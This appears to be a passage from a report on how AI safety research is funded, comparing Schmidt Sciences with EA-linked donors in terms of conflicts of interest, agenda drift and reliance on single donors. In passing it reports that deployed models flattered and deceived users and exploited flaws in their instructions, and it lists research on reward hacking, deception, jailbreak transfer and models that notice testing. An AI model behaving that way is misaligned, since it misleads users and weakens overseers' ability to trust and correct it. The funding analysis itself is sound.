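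Schmidt's influence on policy has drawn more criticism than his safety grants. He led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on how to compete in AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had not publicly disclosed his investments in AI startups while leading the commission (excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*). He and two of the commission's other leaders went on to form the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from one of the Schmidts' funds. EPIC, a privacy group, called it a privatised version of the commission. Goldman (2025) noted in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* that Schmidt still chaired the project when it held a large AI expo in Washington in June 2025.

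Schmidt's philanthropy has also paid for government staff. Politico reported in 2022 that he was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley raised the reports in a letter to the director of the White House science office (Grassley, 2023). The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues in *Working the Refs* that Schmidt helped shape a law that subsidises the US chip industry and could benefit his own investments.

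These reports concern other parts of Schmidt's network, and most predate Schmidt Sciences. They give specialists no reason to doubt a particular professor's results, but they make it harder to present Schmidt's money as a neutral alternative to money from a movement with its own political aims.

The safety program has its own connections to AI companies. OpenAI gave the first cohort access to its models, and one of the grantees, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board. Both connections could improve the research, since academics need access to good models and Kolter knows the subject well. But companies can usually withdraw the access they provide, and Kolter has duties to a company whose models other grantees may be testing.

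### Partners in common

Schmidt Sciences also works with organisations that have EA links, including the Center for AI Safety (its first computing provider) and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a partner in the multi-agent call). Schmidt's calls have also appeared on LessWrong.

Some of these ties matter more than others. Advertising on LessWrong only brings in more applicants, and a computing provider need not have a say in who wins. In the multi-agent call, however, the partners choose the projects together, so an EA-linked organisation helps decide where the money goes. Anyone who distrusts the EA network would have some reason to distrust this call, even if every winner were a professor.

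### If Anthropic's staff fund its critics

The EA-linked route could soon face a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make many of its employees rich, and its seven co-founders were already worth about $8 billion each by October 2026. If the co-founders gave 1% of that to AI safety, the total would be $560 million, or 28 times what Schmidt Sciences expects to spend on safety this year.

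Some of that money could go to nonprofits that test Anthropic's models or criticise its policies. Their donors would then have much of their wealth in Anthropic. Staff at a nonprofit with few other funders might hold back criticism even if no donor asked them to. Outsiders would also find a favourable report less convincing, even if it was honest.

Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares first, or by giving through a fund that chooses grantees without them. Several years of guaranteed money would also help, because critics could publish without worrying about the next renewal. Universities that took these gifts would need similar protections, although a tenured professor would still keep a salary if the donor left.

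## How does the research agenda change under each route?

Funders also influence what researchers study, sometimes without meaning to. Agenda drift, in which research moves away from a program's stated aims, can happen when a funder rewrites its call for proposals, researchers relabel work they would have done anyway, or a close-knit community settles on a few topics.

Schmidt Sciences has changed its agenda a lot since 2024, mostly towards questions the alignment community has worked on for years. There is less evidence that its grantees relabel their work. EA-linked research is probably more exposed to fashions within the community, and depends heavily on the preferences of one very large donor.

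### How Schmidt's agenda changed

| Topic | September 2024 draft | Spring 2025 call | February 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | tests and benchmarks | safety of models that reason at length | misalignment and oversight |
| New methods for making models safer | excluded | included if tied to the theme | included, except safeguards such as filters |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | excluded | human red-teaming excluded | ad hoc attacks excluded, tests of oversight included |
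| Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) | excluded, with one exception | excluded unless tied to the theme | not on the list of exclusions |
| Catastrophic risk | excluded | excluded unless tied to the theme | only some direct tests of dangerous abilities excluded |
| Policy and governance | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The 2025 column describes a call on a single theme, so it is narrower than the other two.

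The 2024 draft was mostly about measurement. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know what makes a good benchmark, whether results from a small model apply to a larger one, and how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. It also planned to fund tests for problems, including inaccuracy, hate speech and breaches of privacy, that were holding back the use of AI in education and healthcare.

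The word "alignment" does not appear in that draft. By contrast, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) organizes most of the research around misalignment, roughly a mismatch between what a model ends up pursuing and what people intended. Measurement is still a large part of the agenda, but Schmidt now also wants tests that work when a model can tell it is being tested. It also aims to oversee models that are better than people at a task, for example by having two models debate so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes.

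Schmidt also reversed its position on funding work to make models safer. In 2024 it would not fund new methods such as activation editing, which alters a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. In 2026 it asked for interventions that change what a model learns. It also narrowed its exclusion of catastrophic risk to direct tests of dangerous abilities that need security clearance or dangerous materials.

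Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants have excluded policy throughout. In 2024, Schmidt Sciences called policy hugely important and said that it and others would fund it separately, so a professor who studies AI regulation has to seek funding outside this program.

Whether a topic is eligible sometimes depends on the purpose of the work. The February 2026 agenda excludes watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in a model's output to show where it came from. Four months later, Schmidt and its partners invited research on watermarking in the multi-agent call, as a way to trace an output to a particular AI agent.

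### Why did it change?

Some of the change was planned. Schmidt wrote in the 2024 draft that it expected to revise the agenda regularly, and that fixes would become relevant later in the program. It makes sense to learn how to measure a problem before paying people to fix it. But the plan doesn't explain why misalignment became so central.

AI had also changed. Leading companies adopted reasoning models in the months after the draft, and by 2026 researchers had documented deployed models flattering users, deceiving them and exploiting flaws in their instructions. Schmidt argued that models had become capable enough for researchers to run experiments on oversight methods they had mostly studied in theory.

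The alignment community probably had some influence too. The 2026 agenda cites Evan Hubinger's 2019 work on how training might produce a model with goals of its own, Paul Christiano's 2021 work on getting models to reveal what they know, and a 2022 piece by Janus, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer. All three predate Schmidt's first draft, so new research alone can't explain why only the later agenda cites them. Schmidt Sciences also advertised the 2026 call on LessWrong, in a post that included most of the agenda.

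But the agenda also draws on control theory and the economics of contracts, and Schmidt consulted experts from universities, companies and nonprofits. Most likely, newer models made some of the community's older ideas testable, and Schmidt's staff then took them up. Citations can't show how much of this was due to personal influence.

Professors may also have helped change the agenda. In the spring 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences let applicants choose which safety problem to work on. The titles of the winning projects mention reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted), scalable oversight, and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them). All of these ideas are in the 2026 agenda, but Schmidt had suggested some of them in the call, so it's hard to tell who influenced whom.

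### Do professors relabel existing work?

Even with a clear agenda, a funder can end up paying for the same research under a new name. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the risk depends on what the donor funds. If a donor endows a professorship in AI safety, Byrnes expects the university to take the money, let its professors carry on as before, and add AI safety terms to press releases and CVs. A grant for a specific professor's project is easier to check, because the donor can compare that project with others inside and outside universities.

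Byrnes was replying to someone who wanted the effective altruism (EA) community to promote academic careers more than independent research. That person did not want donors to stop funding independent researchers, and the two agreed that the best place to do a project depends on the project and the people. Another participant thought academics were better at solving well-defined problems, while the EA community was better at deciding which problems to solve.

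Schmidt's safety grants are for specific projects, so Byrnes's objection to endowed chairs mostly doesn't apply. A professor could still propose work that would have happened anyway, and two members of the first cohort stayed close to their earlier work.

With his Schmidt Sciences grant, Zico Kolter is studying adversarial transfer, or why an attack designed for one AI model also works on others. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* links the project to 2023 research on getting round the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois is creating benchmarks for how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes this work as related to Kang's existing security research.

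This continuity is weak evidence of relabelling. A funder looking for expertise would naturally choose people who had already worked on the subject, and the money may have let them do more of that work or do it sooner. To show relabelling, we would need to know what Kolter and Kang would have done without the grant.

Both Illinois projects suggest that Schmidt applied its 2024 limits loosely. The draft excluded research into cybersecurity capabilities, which Kang measures. It also excluded automated red-teaming, yet Kang's colleague Bo Li is building a virtual environment that uses red-teaming algorithms to evaluate models. However, the draft also invited realistic environments for testing agents safely, and Li's project fits that description.

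Other titles listed by Schmidt Sciences, such as "Formal Verification of Software" and "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses", also seem to fall outside the limits, though titles alone prove little. The draft excluded conventional formal verification because Schmidt doubted that it could establish important safety properties of the largest language models, whereas a project on software may be about checking ordinary code. Schmidt had also said that some work on safety methods would probably grow out of the research it funded. Roughly half of the 27 titles refer to testing or measurement in some form, so the cohort looks fairly close to the original aims.

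### What does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

Research on other fields suggests that funders find it much easier to attract scientists who already work on a topic than to persuade others to switch. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on particular subjects. It estimated how a scientist's decision to apply depended on the money available and on how similar the call was to the scientist's earlier work. The estimates allowed for competition, since a large sum attracts rivals, which may deter some scientists from applying.

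Similarity to a call mattered far more than money in whether scientists applied. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists in the top 1% for similarity were by far the most likely to apply, and that being in that group had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) put the "elasticity of science" at about 0.1, meaning that a 10% increase in expected funding would lead to only about a 1% change in the similarity of a scientist's work to the funder's topic. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that getting a scientist to make a fairly small change of direction (one standard deviation) took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

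Schmidt's 2025 awards were worth at most $500,000 for a whole project. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change direction as NIH scientists, few would do so for these awards. Switching topics probably costs AI researchers less, because they can often keep using the same models and software, while a biologist may need new equipment. Myers limits the conclusion about NIH scientists to science similar to biomedicine and to funding calls on the scale that the NIH used at the time.

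Targeted calls can be worthwhile even if few professors switch topics. Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that pushing researchers out of familiar areas could make their work less influential, which supports funding people already working on the topic, such as Kolter and Kang.

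The evidence on whether changes last is mixed. The NIH scientists who won targeted grants changed direction significantly and kept to their new direction. But in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) found a less lasting effect. They tracked the publication topics of 10,475 British researchers, matching those whose funder had set the grant's aims with similar researchers who had set their own. Grants with aims set by the funder changed researchers' topics more, but the researchers tended to move back toward their earlier topics when the funding ended.

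A Swedish study raises doubts about whether winning a grant changes the direction of research. Mancuso's *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* reports that applicants to targeted calls moved closer to the funder's topic than similar scientists who didn't apply, but rejected applicants moved just as much as winners. Writing the proposal may have changed their plans, or they may have applied because they were already heading that way. Schmidt could run the same comparison on its own applicants, which would be a much better test of relabelling than reading project titles.

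*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found that funding programs in Europe and America changed the descriptions of health research projects more than the content of the resulting papers. This looks more like relabelling. Some scientists may have described old work in new terms, while others may have tried to change their work and found it harder than they expected.

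### Does the pressure to publish discourage exploration?

Even when a funder wants new ideas, a PhD student has to satisfy a supervisor and conference reviewers. Some LessWrong users argue that this steers students towards questions that will reliably produce a paper using today's models. Students have less reason to spend years on a basic question about alignment that may never lead to a publishable result. One user suggested that funders explicitly tell students they won't judge success by publications, but worried that professors would promise students freedom to explore just to get the funding.

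Others replied that a PhD can provide three to five years of fairly secure funding, enough time to try two or more risky projects, and that a hands-off supervisor may allow almost any topic. Grants in a student's own name can protect this freedom. The same people also doubted that paying young researchers with no conditions would work better, because many would lack mentors and useful feedback. One critic of PhDs in machine learning thought a mathematics department might suit exploratory work better, though good supervisors would be rare there too.

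These arguments rest on personal experience, and nobody in the discussion had data on what students with different kinds of funding went on to study. But Schmidt's terms seem to favour work with a clear experiment. In its 2025 call, Schmidt asked for tangible results within 12 to 18 months, and its multi-agent call excludes purely conceptual or philosophical contributions. Adam Shimi's year of work on what it means for a system to have goals, which the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2021, would have been a poor fit for either. Conceptual research probably depends more on EA-linked donors.

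### The surge in mechanistic interpretability

EA-linked funding can concentrate researchers on a few topics even without a central plan. Mechanistic interpretability is the most disputed example. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

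Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described more ordinary incentives in a 2024 paper, including students' need for advisers, funders' need for people to fund, and free pizza. Some university researchers who study language processing took up the subject because so many students wanted to work on it. So universities can follow fashions too, especially when a subject attracts students and money at the same time.

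A topic can also become popular because it is promising, and Hendrycks's explanation is hard to test without knowing why funders made each grant. Universities' record in this area is also disputed. Byrnes argued that companies had made most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, even though it was a well-defined problem that should have suited academics. Someone replied that universities had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools for explaining a model's individual predictions. In late 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

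Schmidt Sciences began its own interpretability pilot the following year, with a stricter aim than learning how models work in general. It wants tools that detect or correct deception better than methods with no access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If questioning the model works as well, there is little practical reason to examine its internals. Schmidt also welcomes evidence that ordinary training methods consistently beat interpretability-based ways of making models more honest. These conditions should make it easier to notice if interpretability has been oversold, although the topic was already fashionable when Schmidt chose it.

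### When the largest donor narrows its interests

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, decided to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It also paused expansion into new causes. It chose not to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, which staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had wanted to explore. Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in more and had time to engage with.

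Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that relying so much on one donor was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. They also said they would have to be more selective about which grants they recommended. Some members of the EA community objected to the decision, so this change in the agenda came from the donor rather than from a community consensus.

By October 2025, Good Ventures had reversed part of this decision. It was again willing to support research on the moral status of AI, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Its AI safety funding kept growing, so the decision affected particular topics much more than the field as a whole. But researchers on those topics had to find another donor in the meantime or work on something else.

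The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an obvious alternative, but Moskovitz now helps fund it too. Schmidt's program also depends on one couple. If they lost interest, a student halfway through a project might have to change topic.
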